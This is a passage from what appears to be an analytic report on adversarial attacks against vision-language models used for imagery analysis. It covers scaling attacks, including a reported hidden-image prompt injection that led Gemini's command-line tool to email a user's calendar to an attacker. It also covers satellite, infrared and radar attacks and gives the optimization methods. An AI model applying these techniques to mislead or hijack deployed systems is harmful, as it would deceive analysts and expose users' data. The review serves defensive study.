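| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Printing and photographing the patches cut the total number of successes from 15 to 8, and an older attack's total from 8 to 2. The sample is small, and all four models were tested on the same ten scenes, but the result shows that a print can mislead a commercial VLM whose weights the attacker doesn't have. It doesn't contradict RAND's conclusion about height, because these were phone photographs of ordinary roads.

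Even large printed words become less effective with distance. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), text placed in front of a vehicle's camera misled the models more than 80 percent of the time overall, but the success rate fell as the distance grew from 1 to 5 meters because the words became too small to read. Lighting and viewing angle made little difference.

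### When resizing reveals a hidden picture

Resizing usually weakens a perturbation, but an attacker who controls a file can use resizing to show the model a different picture from the one a person sees. In an image-scaling attack, a person opens the full-size file and sees, for example, an empty field. The software shrinks the file before passing it to the model, and the smaller version shows a row of tanks. This is close to the ideal attack the ETH Zurich researchers imagined.

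Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to the way common software shrinks pictures. To calculate each new pixel, the software combines a few pixels around one point in the original. If those points are far apart, it ignores everything in between. Let $\beta$ be the original width divided by the new width, and $\sigma$ the width in pixels of the area used around each point. When $\beta$ is larger than $\sigma$, the share of the original pixels that affect the result is about

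$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

Reducing a picture from 2,016 to 336 pixels wide gives $\beta = 6$. The simplest method copies one pixel for each new one, so it uses only 1 in 36 of the original pixels. A common alternative with $\sigma = 2$ uses 1 in 9. The attacker changes those pixels and leaves the rest alone, looking for the smallest change $\Delta$ to the visible picture $S$ that makes the reduced version match a hidden picture $H$:

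$$\min_{\Delta} \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - H| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ at every pixel}$$

This is deliberate aliasing. It requires neither the model's gradients nor a surrogate model, and it would work even on a model that resists every adversarial perturbation, because the model receives a genuine picture of tanks. But the attacker has to know the scaling method and the final size, and resizing the image along the way can destroy the hidden picture. The attack is also impractical on a painted object, since the attacker can't choose which points on it the camera's pixels will sample.

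*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, shows that the problem reached commercial products. The company's researchers hid written instructions in pictures and used them against several of Google's Gemini products and other systems. In one demonstration, a user gave a picture to Gemini's command-line tool, and the hidden text made the tool email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack worked partly because the tool's settings let it act without asking for confirmation.

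Zeeshan and Satti (2025) reported in *Chameleon* that an attack that adapts to the model's responses succeeded 84.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1 percent for fixed versions.

A related attack hides text in the coarse shapes of a busy texture, such as leaves or woven cloth. Shrinking the picture averages the texture away and leaves the letters. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 300 such pictures on four commercial VLMs, counting a success only if the model missed the text at 512 pixels wide but read it in the smaller version. On average, the attack succeeded 58.75 percent of the time at 64 pixels, 17.68 percent at 128, 6.85 percent at 224 and 5.60 percent at 336, so it is mainly a risk for systems that sort thumbnails. Reading the text also rarely led to action. When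 the pictures were on web pages, AI agents behaved as the attacker wanted only about 4 percent of the time.

Filters that weaken ordinary perturbations had almost no effect on this attack. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, it succeeded 68 percent of the time without a filter and 67 to 69 percent with one. Comparing the text that a model reads from a picture at several sizes worked better, cutting success from 61.4 to 24.3 percent without rejecting any of 70 clean pictures. This check still cut success from 42.5 to 15 percent after the attacker adapted to it. The model has to read every picture ten extra times, which would take a lot of computation for a large collection.

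The original kind of scaling attack is easier to stop. If the software averages all the original pixels, the attacker has to change so much of the picture that a person would probably notice. Quiring and colleagues also propose cleaning the pixels that the scaling method will use. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection of attacks that replace the whole reduced picture, even when the attacker knows about the detector. But *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found most existing defenses ineffective against an attacker who exploits weaknesses in the scaling method and the model together.

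Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or always showing users the version that the model receives. An intelligence agency could do the latter by storing the shrunken image with the model's answer, so that an analyst checking the answer sees the image the model received.

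## Attacks on models that read satellite, aerial and street-level photographs

Most of the attacks described so far used everyday ground-level photographs. Overhead images differ in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. Kuckreja, Danish and colleagues (2023), in *GeoChat*, list the main difficulties for a VLM: many objects are small, their sizes vary widely, and the model has to interpret single regions as well as the whole scene. *Can Vision-Language Models Think from the Sky?* (2026) adds that objects in high-altitude drone images are often densely packed and that their orientation is ambiguous.

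Suppose a satellite tile is 1,024 pixels wide at 0.3 meters per pixel, and software shrinks it to 504 pixels wide for the model. Each 14-by-14-pixel square the vision encoder processes then covers about 8.5 by 8.5 meters of ground, so a whole truck may fit inside one square. The model therefore has to rely heavily on context, such as whether a pale rectangle is on a road (probably a truck) or in a field (probably a shed).

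Researchers have built specialized VLMs for overhead images. Kuckreja and colleagues made GeoChat by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on about 306,000 pairs of overhead images and instructions, and raised its input size from 336 to 504 pixels. Irvin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built TEOChat, which compares up to eight images of the same place, for example before and after a disaster. TEOChat answered 90 percent of questions about disaster damage correctly. But when it had to locate individual buildings, it scored 38.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes missed and false detections, while a specialist model scored 85.9.

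These models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *SenseBench* (2026) tested 29 VLMs on degraded overhead images and found that they often wrote confident descriptions with no basis in the image. In *RemoteShield* (2026), heavier image corruption cut one model's accuracy at locating objects from 54 to 36 percent. An odd description is therefore weak evidence of tampering, which makes an attack easier to miss.

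### Making one landscape pass for another

Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, published the most direct test of targeted attacks on VLMs that read overhead images. Their attack, also called GeoThreat, alters one image so that a VLM describes a different one. It uses five CLIP encoders as surrogates. For each image, an encoder produces one embedding for the whole scene and one for each square. GeoThreat tries to match both kinds by minimizing

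$$\big(1-\cos(z, z^{t})\big) + \lambda\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(z_i, r_i)\Big)$$

averaged over the surrogates. Here $z$ and $z^t$ are the whole-scene embeddings of the altered image and the target, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The second term covers $N$ selected squares of the altered image. For each square's embedding $z_i$, the attack builds a reference $r_i$ by blending the embeddings of the target's squares, giving the most weight to those that correspond best. The number $\lambda$ sets how much these local details count.

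The attack selects squares of the image that strongly affect the whole-scene embedding and can be pushed toward the target. In one example, models described an altered image of a residential area as parking lots with cars, getting both the setting and the objects wrong.

Fu and colleagues drew 500 image pairs from two public collections, UCM and SIRI-WHU. The two images in a pair showed different types of land cover, and each served in turn as the image to alter and as the target. The perturbation budget was 16/255. As in the tests on everyday photographs, an attack counted as a success only if the similarity score was above 0.5. The table compares GeoThreat with M-Attack, which was designed for everyday photographs.

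| Model | GeoThreat, altering UCM | GeoThreat, altering SIRI-WHU | M-Attack, altering UCM | M-Attack, altering SIRI-WHU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0% | 88.0% | 46.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.6% | 83.0% | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.2% | 80.8% | 21.8% | 36.4% |
| GeoChat | 72.0% | 75.0% | 32.8% | 38.6% |
| TEOChat | 70.8% | 72.6% | 42.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 70.6% | 11.8% | 20.4% |

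Unaltered images never counted as successes, so chance matches can't explain these rates. But many matches were loose, with average similarity of 0.50 and 0.61 on GPT-5-mini and between 0.61 and 0.64 on the two specialized models.

Overhead imagery doesn't seem to protect a model by itself, because GeoThreat's results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B are close to the 82.1 percent that IAU-FOA achieved on the same model with everyday photographs.

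Specialized training didn't help much either. GeoChat is LLaVA-1.5 with extra training, and GeoThreat succeeded against it only 1 to 6 percentage points less often than against LLaVA-1.5. A likely reason is that the developers of both GeoChat and TEOChat trained the language model but left the CLIP encoder's weights unchanged. An agency that adapted an open VLM the same way would probably get little protection.

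Fu and colleagues conclude from a separate classification test that the specialized models are more vulnerable than general ones. The captioning results don't support this, since all three general open models were at least as easy to mislead.

One of the five surrogates has the same design as the encoder in GeoChat and TEOChat, but this alone does not seem to explain the high success rates. When Fu and colleagues ran an older attack with only that surrogate, it succeeded just 9 to 21 percent of the time on the two specialized models. With only a larger CLIP surrogate, the same attack did better on TEOChat, succeeding 23 and 36 percent of the time.

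Most of GeoThreat's improvement over the older attack probably comes from parts of the method other than matching local details, such as randomly shuffling blocks of the image during optimization. With only the whole-scene term, GeoThreat succeeded 42.2 percent of the time on GPT-5-mini when altering UCM images, compared with 50 percent for the full method. The older attack, which also matches whole scenes, succeeded 8.8 percent of the time with all five surrogates. Fu and colleagues credit shuffling for the good results of SSA-CWA, a 2023 attack that beat several newer ones in their test.

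All of these attacks digitally altered land-cover images of 224 by 224 pixels. Fu and colleagues didn't test military targets, live feeds or anything a camera had recorded after the alteration. The results therefore apply to image files supplied by others, not to a government's own satellites. Like the tests on everyday photographs, this one left out the smaller errors an opponent would usually want, such as a description that is correct except for two missing launchers.

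### Clouds that bring up the wrong reference material

Some systems look up reference texts before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever, usually a model like CLIP, embeds the satellite image and finds the stored texts with the closest embeddings. A VLM then answers using both the image and the texts. An attacker who changes which texts the retriever finds can mislead the VLM without targeting it directly.

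In *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CloudWeb, an attack that lays artificial cloud and haze over an image. It adjusts features such as the clouds' thickness and texture to move the image's embedding toward texts about weather and away from texts about the real scene. CloudWeb needs a copy of the retriever's encoder, or a similar one, but it finds effective clouds by trial and error rather than with gradients.

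The researchers tested the attack on 700 images from seven collections. With GeoRSCLIP, a retriever trained on overhead imagery, the share of images with a weather text among the top five results rose from 0.7 to 43.3 percent. Random clouds raised it to only 5.6 percent. The attack was much weaker on some other retrievers, reaching 8.6 percent on RemoteCLIP and 12.9 percent on a small version of OpenAI's CLIP. Disrupting retrieval is much easier than steering it toward a chosen subject, since blurring the images changed the top five results almost every time but hardly ever brought up weather texts.

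Han and colleagues gave six VLMs the 303 images for which the attack on GeoRSCLIP had worked, along with the top three retrieved texts, to see how the answers changed. A language model used as a judge flagged unsupported claims about weather in 30 percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers and 61 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's. These are 13 and 27 percent of all 700 images, assuming that none of the other 397 would have produced such an answer.

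Some of these answers are less wrong than the rates suggest. The altered images do contain clouds, so a model that mentions clouds is partly describing what it received. Other examples are more serious:

- Asked how many buildings an image showed, LLaVA-1.5 first answered that there were many, then that there were none.
- Asked what had changed between two images, Qwen2.5-VL first reported a new road through a wood. After the attack, it reported that a forest with a visible road had given way to cloud, and no longer said that the road was new.
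- Several models added a pond to a description of farmland. They had not mentioned one before the attack, and it probably came from the retrieved texts.

In these examples, both the image and the reference texts had changed, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Clouds that cover buildings can make a model miss them even without a misleading text.

The attack remained almost as effective after JPEG compression, resizing and mild blurring, presumably because clouds are large, smooth shapes. It also worked better with a larger reference library, probably because there were more weather texts to find.

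Strangely, clouds made for GeoRSCLIP worked better on three of the four other retrievers than clouds made for those retrievers. On RemoteCLIP, they succeeded 18.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for clouds made for RemoteCLIP. Han and colleagues say the attack weakens somewhat when transferred, but that was true of only one retriever. The search was short, so it may often have missed the best clouds, and an attacker who searched longer might do better.

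Han and colleagues showed 30 people one image altered by CloudWeb, and 21 judged its clouds to be artificial. The attack can only be carried out digitally, because nobody can arrange real clouds in the required pattern.

### Street-level photographs and projected light

Analysts also use street-level photographs, often to work out where something happened. *GeoShield* (2025) describes faint perturbations that prevent VLMs, including those whose weights the attacker doesn't have, from identifying where a photograph was taken. It presents them as a privacy protection, but an opponent could use them on pictures of its own forces. A person could still recognize the street because the visible clues remain.

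Physical attacks at street level often involve vehicles. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) optimizes a texture for a vehicle's whole surface. The attack targets the output of the encoder and connecting network instead of particular words, so that one texture can mislead a driving model on several tasks.

Light can mislead a model without changing the object's surface. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) digitally altered the lighting in photographs, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption score from 78.6 to 63.7 out of 100. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* introduced an attack called MSLA, which adds a colored triangle of light to part of the scene. Like CloudWeb, MSLA finds its settings by trial and error, without needing gradients.

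In the digital test, the researchers added triangles to 300 everyday photographs. OpenAI's CLIP had to pick one of 80 labels for each photograph, and its accuracy fell from 93 to 11 percent. Three other versions of CLIP fell from 97 or 98 percent to between 23 and 36 percent. The researchers then showed six VLMs pictures made to fool the encoders. Caption scores fell by 16 to 28 points, and question-answering scores fell by 38 to 57 points. LLaVA-1.5's caption score, for example, fell to 56.2, and its question-answering score fell from 68 to 24.

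Captions may seem more robust than labels because the two are measured differently. A caption can misidentify one object and still describe most of the scene correctly, while a label is either right or wrong. The attack also targeted the label and stopped searching once it was wrong. A mostly correct caption could still mislead an analyst as much as a wrong label if the analyst needs to know about the misidentified object. The question-answering results suggest this, since a question often depends on a single detail.

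In some of the errors, the models may have been naming the light itself. Under attack, one VLM called a swan a kite and another called a tire a pink umbrella, and a colored triangle of light looks a bit like a kite or an umbrella. A person would also see the triangle but probably wouldn't mistake it for an object.

For the physical test, the researchers projected triangles onto everyday objects and filmed them for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. They had optimized each triangle on video of the same scene, so the attack didn't have to work from a new viewpoint. In the published examples, the models described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink" and mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. The paper doesn't give the distances or an overall success rate for captions and questions, but it reports the share of video frames that each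 version of CLIP labeled wrongly in its examples.

Those examples also suggest that digital results are a poor guide to which model is safest. OpenAI's CLIP lost the most accuracy in the digital test but was among the more resistant models in the physical one. EVA-CLIP lost the least accuracy digitally but was among the more vulnerable models physically. With so few filmed scenes, the reversal could be due to chance.

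Projected light would be hard to use outdoors in daylight, because the sun would wash out all but a very strong beam. Sunlight doesn't wash out the written words used in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*.

### Digital and physical results compared

The evidence on physical attacks against overhead imagery comes from vehicle detectors and similar models, not VLMs. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patches made with the weights of the detector they were attacking. Of the three layouts they tried, the one that worked best digitally was not the best outdoors. The best outdoor layout cut the detector's confidence to 20 to 34 percent of its normal level.

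*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared every decal with a control of the same size, because covering part of a vehicle can hide it from a detector whatever the pattern. Much of the decals' apparent success against detectors came simply from adding an object. Their net success rate did not exceed 2.6 percent against any detector. A physical test found no sign that the attack carried over from simulation, but the test was too small to rule out the effect seen there.

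| Attack | Model and scene | Digital result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoThreat | VLMs describing land-cover images | 50 to 88% targeted success | Not tested |
| CloudWeb | Retrievers for overhead images | Weather texts in the top five for 9 to 43% of images | Not tested |
| MSLA | CLIP labeling everyday objects | Accuracy down from 93–98% to 11–36% | Wrong labels in some video frames |
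| MSLA | VLMs describing everyday scenes | Caption scores down 16 to 28 points | Selected examples, no overall rate |
| Patches by Woo and Lee | Overhead vehicle detector | Confidence down by up to 86% | Confidence down by 66 to 80% with the best layout |
| Decals by Shrestha and colleagues | Overhead detectors and models that outline objects | 12.1% success in simulation | No effect detected; upper bound of 13.3% |

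The results of the two overhead tests with printed patterns may be compatible. Woo and Lee measured lower confidence, which doesn't always make a detector miss a vehicle, and they attacked a detector whose weights they had. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier test by Du and colleagues in which printed patches on and near cars worked from above. RAND's patches failed above about 100 feet, so camera height probably explains some of the disagreement.

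None of these studies placed a physical pattern in an overhead scene and asked a VLM to describe it. Shrestha and colleagues came closest with a simulated decal attack on CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names. Limiting the decal to colors their printer could reproduce weakened the attack on CLIPSeg but strengthened it on three of the six models with a fixed list of classes.

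## Attacks on infrared recognition

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, so it works in the dark without a lamp. A surface at absolute temperature $T$ radiates roughly

$$M = e\,\sigma T^4$$

where $\sigma$ is a physical constant and $e$, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the surface. Near room temperature (about 300 kelvin), one degree of warming raises $M$ by about 1.3 percent. *A Study on Presentation Attack Detection in Thermal Infrared* puts the smallest temperature difference a camera can detect at about 0.03 to 0.13 degrees for typical uncooled cameras and below 0.02 degrees for cooled ones.

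A printed color pattern mostly disappears in a thermal image because inks of different colors on the same sheet have the same temperature and usually similar emissivity, so the camera records them as nearly the same gray. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo et al., 2026) lists further obstacles: heat spreads sideways and blurs the pattern's edges, thermal cameras have fairly few pixels, and each pixel holds one intensity instead of three color values. Large, smooth temperature differences, such as a warm engine against cool ground, remain visible, so a physical attack has to use coarse shapes.

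### From hiding people to misdescribing them

Most physical attacks on infrared recognition have tried to hide people from detectors. Only the first ones needed a power supply. Attackers usually had to optimize them for a particular person, pose or scene. Hu and colleagues instead made one reusable pattern and report a success rate of 92.59 percent in physical tests at 4.8 to 8.4 meters, with weaker results farther away.

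*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a well-controlled physical test. Volunteers wore adversarial clothing, clothing with a random pattern, or ordinary clothing while turning in front of a thermal camera 3, 5 or 7 meters away. The detector missed the adversarial clothing in 80 percent of frames indoors and 77 percent outdoors. It missed the random pattern in 27 and 23 percent, and ordinary clothing in 7 and 8 percent. Most of the effect therefore came from optimizing the pattern.

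The attack worked more than 78 percent of the time at distances from 3 to 8 meters, but weakened quickly beyond that range. Crossed arms lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues note that the pattern fades in weather above 30 degrees Celsius, when its temperature approaches that of the body. In digital tests on nine other detectors, a pattern made for one detector succeeded 26 to 58 percent of the time, while a pattern made for three detectors at once succeeded 70 to 81 percent of the time.

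There is less work on vehicles. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) describes hiding a vehicle from a detector designed for aerial images. But *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), which targets real vehicles, notes that all the earlier infrared attacks it reviews targeted pedestrians or model cars. Some attacks, including CFGPatch and the clothing in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), target visible and thermal images together.

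An infrared VLM is usually an ordinary VLM with some further training on infrared images. It can fail in more ways than a detector can, for example by describing a person as an animal.

### One reusable patch

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, April 2026) presents UCGP, an attack that uses one patch on many infrared images. The attacker can read the embeddings from the model's vision encoder but has no access to its gradients or weights. This combination is unusual, because commercial services that return only text don't reveal embeddings, and someone who has downloaded an open encoder can calculate gradients as well. Hu and colleagues describe their setting as suited to auditing a model, and leave attacks on text-only services to future work.

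The attack starts with the embeddings of ordinary infrared images of people. It calculates their average, $\mu$, and the main directions in which they differ from one another, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. These directions reflect normal variation, such as pose and distance. If $z'$ is the embedding of an image with the patch added, the attack tries to increase

$$r = \lVert (I - UU^{\mathsf T})(z' - \mu) \rVert^2$$

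The matrix $I - UU^{\mathsf T}$ removes the normal variation, so $r$ measures how far the patch moves the image along directions where pictures of people rarely differ. A second term rewards patches that change which images have similar embeddings, and a third limits the patch's size and contrast. An evolutionary search generates candidate patches, tests them under simulated bending and camera conditions (expectation over transformation), and keeps those that score better. Without the term based on $r$, the attack's success rate on OpenAI's CLIP fell from 94 to 35 percent.

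The main test used 300 infrared images of people, which other researchers had synthesized from everyday color photographs. An encoder chose one of 80 labels for each image, and the attack succeeded if the label was anything other than "person". The table also shows the best result from three older infrared attacks that Hu and colleagues adapted to the task.

| Encoder | UCGP | Best older attack |
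|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.3% | 22.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 61.7% | 34.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 48.0% | 27.7% |
| Meta-CLIP | 34.3% | 20.7% |

A patch with a random layout fooled OpenAI's CLIP only 5.3 percent of the time, so covering part of a person does not explain the result. The wrong labels were often absurd, such as "zebra" and "frisbee."

Meta-CLIP is probably less robust than the 34 percent in the table suggests. In a separate transfer test, a patch made for OpenAI's CLIP fooled Meta-CLIP 51 percent of the time, more often than the patch made for Meta-CLIP. A Meta-CLIP patch made with images from a different collection succeeded 70 percent of the time. The search evidently missed better patches, so the 34 percent figure reflects the limits of the search as much as the robustness of the encoder.

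Hu and colleagues seem to have made and tested the patch on the same 300 synthetic images, since they do not describe a separate set for the main test. Their tests on four collections of real thermal images are therefore important. In those tests, the patch made for OpenAI's CLIP succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time, and the patches made for the other encoders succeeded 12 to 51 percent of the time. When they tried each patch on the three encoders it was not made for, using the synthetic images, it succeeded 6 to 51 percent of the time.

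The patch did less damage to full VLMs. GPT-5 scored the outputs of six of them out of 100, and the patch lowered caption scores by 15 to 20 points and question-answering scores by 16 to 23. LLaVA-1.5's caption score, for example, fell from 66 to 49. The captions stayed fluent but often got the subject or action wrong, so an analyst could not spot the errors from the writing alone.

Patches made for other kinds of object worked against OpenAI's CLIP on 99 percent of dogs, 61 percent of cars and 56 percent of bicycles. Hu and colleagues suggest that a patch covers less of what identifies a rigid or elongated object. If so, military vehicles may be harder targets than people.

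### Physical results and defenses

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues filmed a person wearing the patch with an infrared camera, at distances of 6.2 to 11.0 meters indoors and 7.8 to 12.6 meters outdoors. They used the digital patch design without optimizing it again. The attack succeeded in 70.76 percent of frames indoors and 73.96 percent outdoors.

These rates show that the effect can survive a real camera, but they are rough. The researchers took three frames per second from about 80 to 90 seconds of video per scene, or at most about 270 frames. Neighboring frames are very similar, so they provide much less evidence than 270 independent trials would. The difference between indoors and outdoors is too small to mean anything. The paper also gives no error rate for the same scenes without the patch, a baseline that Zhu and colleagues included in their clothing test. The physical results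 appear to be for OpenAI's CLIP, the most vulnerable of the four encoders.

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of defense digitally, starting from the 94.33 percent success rate on OpenAI's CLIP:

| Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 94.33% |
| Image repair, patch location unknown | 45.33% |
| Image repair, patch location known | 24.67% |
| Further training on patched images | 15.33% |
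| The same training, against a newly optimized patch | 78.00% |

In the last two rows, training protected the encoder well against the patch it had been trained on, but an attacker who ran the search again regained most of the lost effect. The better repair result assumes that the defender already knows where the patch is. The paper doesn't report how much either defense lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

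### Three attacks tested only on digital files

Three other attacks on infrared models have not been tested physically: *AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *InfraQR* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Images | What the attacker has | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCGP | Synthetic infrared, plus four real thermal collections | The encoder's embeddings | Yes |
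| AirflowAttack | "Infrared-style" overhead images | One surrogate encoder | No |
| InfraPatch | Synthetic infrared | The target model's weights | No |
| InfraQR | Infrared images from the Infrared-Image-Instruct-12K collection | The encoder's weights | No |

AirflowAttack is the closest to intelligence work because it uses overhead scenes. It adds the same pattern, which resembles turbulent warm air, to every image. Su and colleagues optimized the pattern on one version of OpenAI's CLIP and tested it on five encoders with 9,720 images. It changed the chosen label in 38 to 54 percent of images, averaging 48.5 percent. Four unoptimized kinds of simulated sensor noise and air turbulence changed the label in an average of 28 to 37 percent of images. A change counted as a success even if the original label was wrong.

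AirflowAttack lost its advantage over ordinary noise on full VLMs. The six models tested were already poor at naming the type of scene, with an average accuracy of 25.4 percent before any attack. Accuracy fell to 18.1 percent under AirflowAttack and 18.0 percent under simulated turbulence. AirflowAttack's optimized pattern therefore did about the same harm as the turbulence, while altering the pixels less than half as much on average.

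Su and colleagues highlight a rise in Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on questions about thermal clues, from 86.6 to 94.4 percent. They argue that the model mistook the added pattern for thermal evidence, such as convection. That may be true, but all four kinds of unoptimized noise also raised the score to about 94 percent, so the effect isn't specific to the attack.

It is also doubtful that these images are thermal measurements. Su and colleagues searched five public collections of captioned overhead images, mostly ordinary color pictures, and kept those whose filenames or metadata indicated infrared. They call the results "infrared-style." They did not show that anyone could produce the pattern with real heat. The pattern looks plausible in an image because it resembles natural airflow, but an attacker would still have to control the air in front of the sensor.

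In InfraPatch, a targeted attack, Hu and colleagues always tried to make the model report a giraffe. They had the weights of ten infrared-adapted models and optimized a separate patch for each image, covering about 5 percent of the picture. Depending on the model, success meant choosing "giraffe" as the label, mentioning one in a caption, or answering yes when asked whether one was present. The attack succeeded 86 to 100 percent of the time, and two versions of LLaVA wrongly answered yes in every valid trial. Unoptimized patches of the same size never made a model report a giraffe.

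Those rates exclude images that a classifier had mislabeled before the attack. OpenAI's CLIP had correctly labeled only 165 of the 300 synthetic images, so the attack's 95 percent success rate against CLIP refers to those 165. Hu and colleagues also adapted three older attacks, whose simpler shapes suit physical use, and these succeeded only 1 to 15 percent of the time. The restrictions on shape may explain part of the gap, but the older attacks also searched without gradients, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The InfraPatch paper explicitly makes no claim about physical use.

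*QR-Structured Thermal Triggers for Targeted Semantic Attacks on Infrared Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another targeted attack, found without using gradients. It reports that images altered to change a label also pushed the models' captions and answers toward the target.

InfraQR showed that a patch can fool a model without touching the object. Li and colleagues added patches near the edges of 300 infrared images, which cut the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 98.67 to 0.70 percent. Meta-CLIP fell from 97 to 11 percent, which is further evidence that it had resisted UCGP because that attack's search was weak. EVA-CLIP was the most resistant, with 62 percent accuracy.

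Little of this carried over to captions. The attack lowered the captions' similarity to those for the clean images by an average of about 20 points out of 100. But three older attacks lowered it by 15 to 18 points, even though they had cut the encoders' accuracy by at most 16 percentage points, so almost any patch seems to change a caption. The attack did better on questions, lowering accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points, compared with 2 to 10 for the older attacks. In this test, though, the attacker knew the question and the correct answer in advance.

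### How far this is from an airborne sensor

The UCGP test differs from military sensing mainly in distance. Its longest distance was 12.6 meters (about 41 feet), though Hu and colleagues' camera had a rated sensitivity better than 0.018 degrees, comparable to a cooled camera. RAND's printed patches stopped working against a drone's ordinary camera above roughly 100 feet.

Even with a longer lens, the long wavelength of infrared light limits how much detail the camera can resolve. Many thermal cameras work at wavelengths around 10 micrometers, about 18 times that of green light. At a range of 10 kilometers, a lens 10 centimeters wide can't separate points less than about 1.2 meters apart, compared with 7 centimeters for green light. At 4 micrometers, the limit would be about 0.5 meters. A person would be little more than a blob, and any pattern on their clothing would be invisible.

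An attack from that range would need heat differences spanning an area the size of a vehicle or a building, and they would have to last as the sun, wind and engine changed the surrounding temperatures. The air also absorbs some of the radiation and emits its own, which lowers the contrast. But a blurred image has less detail for the model to use, so a coarse disturbance might have more effect than it would up close. None of these studies measured that effect or asked a VLM to describe a physically altered object filmed from the air with a thermal camera.

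The physical results are more relevant to close-range cameras, such as those on a perimeter fence or a ground robot. The digital results apply to files the attacker supplies, such as thermal drone footage posted online, where the attacker doesn't have to control heat. But the strongest targeted results required access to the model's weights, and none of these attacks was tested on a leading commercial model.

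### Who wrote the studies

Chengyin Hu and Jiahuan Long co-wrote the papers on UCGP, AirflowAttack, InfraPatch, InfraQR and Chen and colleagues' attack. The five papers also use many of the same models and older attacks for comparison, so their similar results are weaker evidence than they would be from five independent teams.

Three of UCGP's eleven authors work at the Defense Innovation Institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science, a research academy of the Chinese armed forces. Two of them also wrote a 2023 paper with Hu on attacking infrared pedestrian detectors. This shows that Chinese military researchers have studied these weaknesses for several years and can exploit them in a laboratory, but not that China's armed forces have such an attack in service or plan to build one. Researchers need the same experiments to protect their own systems, and staff at Thales and Singapore's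 DSO National Laboratories have also published attacks on VLMs. Most of UCGP's authors work at civilian universities, and the paper lists a regional program for young researchers as its funder. The team also released its code, which a military planning to use this particular patch would have had good reason to keep secret.

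## Attacks on radar image recognition

Distance limits radar attacks less than infrared ones because synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can record fine detail from many kilometers away. SAR also works at night and through smoke, and companies now sell SAR images from their own satellites. But software calculates a SAR image from radio echoes, and most changes to its pixels don't correspond to anything an attacker could put on the ground.

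### How echoes become an image

A SAR sensor sends out radio pulses as it flies past a scene and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. To separate objects at the same distance, software compares echoes from successive points on the flight path, since the distance to each object changes differently as the radar moves. The smallest separation the radar can resolve is about

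$$\frac{c}{2B} \ \text{ in distance} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda}{4\sin(\phi/2)} \ \text{ along the flight path}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $B$ is the band of frequencies in the pulse, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, and $\phi$ is the angle through which the radar views the scene. For the radar behind MSTAR, the best-known public collection of SAR images of vehicles, these come to about 25 and 31 centimeters. Neither formula includes the distance to the scene, so detail does not fade with range as it does for a lens, provided that the echoes are strong enough and the flight path long enough. An object that is visible to radar from 5 kilometers may also be visible to a satellite.

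A smooth, flat surface usually reflects the pulse away from the radar and looks dark. Surfaces that meet at right angles send the pulse back toward the radar and look bright. Zhang and colleagues at RAND explain that man-made objects tend to be bright because they are smooth and have many right angles. In a SAR image, a tank is mostly a cluster of bright points beside a dark shadow where the pulse couldn't reach. A corner reflector, a passive metal device built around right angles, produces a bright point much larger than itself.

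Each pixel in a SAR image combines the echoes from everything in a small patch of ground. Echoes are waves, so the result depends on their timing as well as their strength. Two echoes with strengths of 3 and 4 can combine to give anything from 1 to 7. At MSTAR's wavelength of about 3 centimeters, moving one of the two reflecting objects 8 millimeters farther from the radar can change the result from 7 to 1. This interference gives SAR images a grainy texture called speckle. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to make SAR classifiers more robust, argues that noise and low contrast make SAR classifiers more sensitive to perturbations than classifiers of ordinary photographs.

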